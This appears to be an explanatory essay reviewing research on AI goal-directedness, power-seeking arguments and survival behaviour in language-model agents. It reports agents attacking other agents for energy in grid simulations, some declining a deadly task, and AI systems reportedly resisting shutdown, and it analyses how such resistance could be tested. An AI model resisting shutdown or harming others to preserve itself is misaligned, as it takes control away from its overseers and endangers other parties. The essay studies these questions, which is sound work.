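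A bias toward having more choices can conflict with staying alive. In Gallow's example, an agent called Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Other things being equal, if Sia's desires are chosen at random, she is more likely to play, because only playing can lead to further choices.

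This is consistent with Turner and colleagues' theorem. Both results favour acts that keep more final outcomes available, and both give a tie when there are only two. In the theorem, shutdown closes off every other state, while in the roulette game the safe option closes off the later choices. Most real shutdowns look more like the one in the theorem, since a robot that is off makes no more decisions unless someone turns it on again.

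Gallow's other objection is that the drawbacks of gathering resources can outweigh the benefits. Being a billionaire would help many people achieve their aims, but most don't try to become one because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, if Sia wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources first would delay the delivery. In the coffee example, a large c has the same effect.

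The results about random goals matter most when nobody knows a system's goals. If engineers have trained a robot to fetch coffee and it does pursue that goal, they can check the four premises directly. Gallow himself thinks it would be better to study which desires, if any, future systems are likely to have.

### How fully a model uses its abilities

The coffee argument assumes that a system uses its abilities to pursue its goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They say that earlier measures, including one that MacDermott and colleagues published in 2024, confused goal-directedness with ability by defining it as the tendency to achieve a goal. A weak model that uses most of its ability and a strong model that uses little of its ability could get the same score.

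They therefore compare a model's performance with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result).

A model scores 0 if it acts at random and 1 if it makes full use of its abilities, much as in Lee and McShea's formula for persistence. Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of three blocks, 6, 8 and 10 cm high. Random choices give 16 cm on average. If the model can measure well enough to reach 17.8 cm but averages 16.9 cm, its score is (16.9 − 16)/(17.8 − 16), or 0.5.

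In the experiments, the blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of a tenth of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, a single measurement has a typical error of 0.8 cm, and averaging 16 measurements reduces this to 0.2 cm. Everitt and colleagues first asked each model only to estimate a block's height, which showed how well it could measure, and then gave it the whole task. They tested eight models, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks.

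Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. On a task that required planning and building, both scored very high despite imperfect results, because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level of its full ability.

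So at least these models, which date from 2025 or earlier, can have an ability without using it for a goal. The models ranked similarly across tasks, but all the tasks involved blocks. The method also assumes that a model makes a full effort on the small tasks, and it measures only effort toward the goal in the prompt. A model trained to keep its answers short might take few measurements because it was following that other goal.

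*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also looks inside the model. In its behavioural tests, an agent coped well with instrumental goals and with changes that left a task equally difficult, but irrelevant cues resembling goals affected its behaviour. The researchers then used *probes*, simple programs designed to read particular information from the numbers inside a network, to test for information about the goal before and after the model reasoned. A probe can show that such information is present, but the model might not be using it.

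### Simulated worlds where energy runs out

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language-model agents in a situation similar to the battery problem. The agents live on a 30-by-30 grid. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, and gains 50 when it finds a source of energy. If it runs out, it dies and the program removes it. Agents can also share energy, attack one another and use 150 units to reproduce. The prompt explained these rules without telling the agents to survive.

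Agents gathered two to three times as much energy when the prompt gave the coordinates of nearby energy sources as when it showed their surroundings as a map made of text characters.

In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials. An attack could gain at most 20 units, so it could only postpone the attacker's death by up to 20 steps.

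Masumori and Ikegami then added one sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 per cent.

The paper doesn't give the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the averages and standard deviations for sharing also fit six trials. With six trials, GPT-4o would have attacked in five of six without the extra sentence and one of six with it. If the sentence made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 8 per cent of the time. Masumori and Ikegami also conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in this test.

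In another experiment, the agents had to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. When the route was safe, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always complied. When it crossed poison that the prompt described as deadly, each complied a third of the time. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied on both routes.

Masumori and Ikegami interpret the refusals as self-preservation overriding the task. But the three models that always complied made about half as much progress on the poisoned route, which suggests the poison may have killed them before they reached the treasure. An agent that expected this would have had reason to avoid the poison even if it cared only about the treasure.

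### Imitation, regulation and resistance to shutdown

Masumori and Ikegami attribute the survival behaviour to the models' training text, which contains many examples of people reasoning about how to stay alive. They leave open whether the models form their own goals or only reproduce patterns. The prompts also encouraged talk of survival by telling agents that they could "die" and "kill" others, and by asking them to describe their "thoughts and feelings". However, leaving out the word "kill" made little difference in preliminary tests.

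Within the simulation, an agent's energy count resembles a robot's battery reading, but the model doesn't run on that energy. When the count reaches zero, the program removes the agent's character from the grid, while the model keeps running on the same servers and may be controlling the other characters too.

Behaviour learned from text can still regulate a variable such as energy. If a model has learned from stories that hungry people look for food, and its character looks for food whenever its energy is low, the character's energy may well stay within limits. A researcher could test for this by changing the energy level while keeping the prompt's wording the same. A regulating agent should search harder at 10 units than at 300, and search less once it has eaten. An agent that only imitates survival talk might write about desperation at both levels if the prompt mentions death.

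The researcher could also change the wording without changing the danger, for example by replacing "you die" with "your turn ends". The game sentence did something like this, since it left the energy rules unchanged. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's lower attack rate in the game shows that its earlier attacks came from a genuine survival instinct. The result fits imitation at least as well, because only the description of the danger had changed.

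Researchers have reported AI systems resisting shutdown. Some people see this as self-preservation, while others think the systems were trying to finish their tasks or had received ambiguous instructions. If ambiguous instructions caused the resistance, it should stop once researchers tell the system clearly that shutdown takes priority. If a system resists so that its task gets finished, it should stop resisting when the task is done or when another system is certain to finish it. Resistance that continued despite clear instructions and with no task left would be much stronger evidence of self-preservation.

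A battery-powered robot allows a more direct test, because its energy reading describes the supply it runs on. Suppose a language model plans the robot's movements, and an engineer makes the gauge read "full" while the battery drains. If the robot normally returns to its charger in time but now stays out until its battery runs out, the gauge was part of a loop that kept it running. Any text it produces about fearing a flat battery wasn't part of that loop if it appears just as often whatever the gauge shows.
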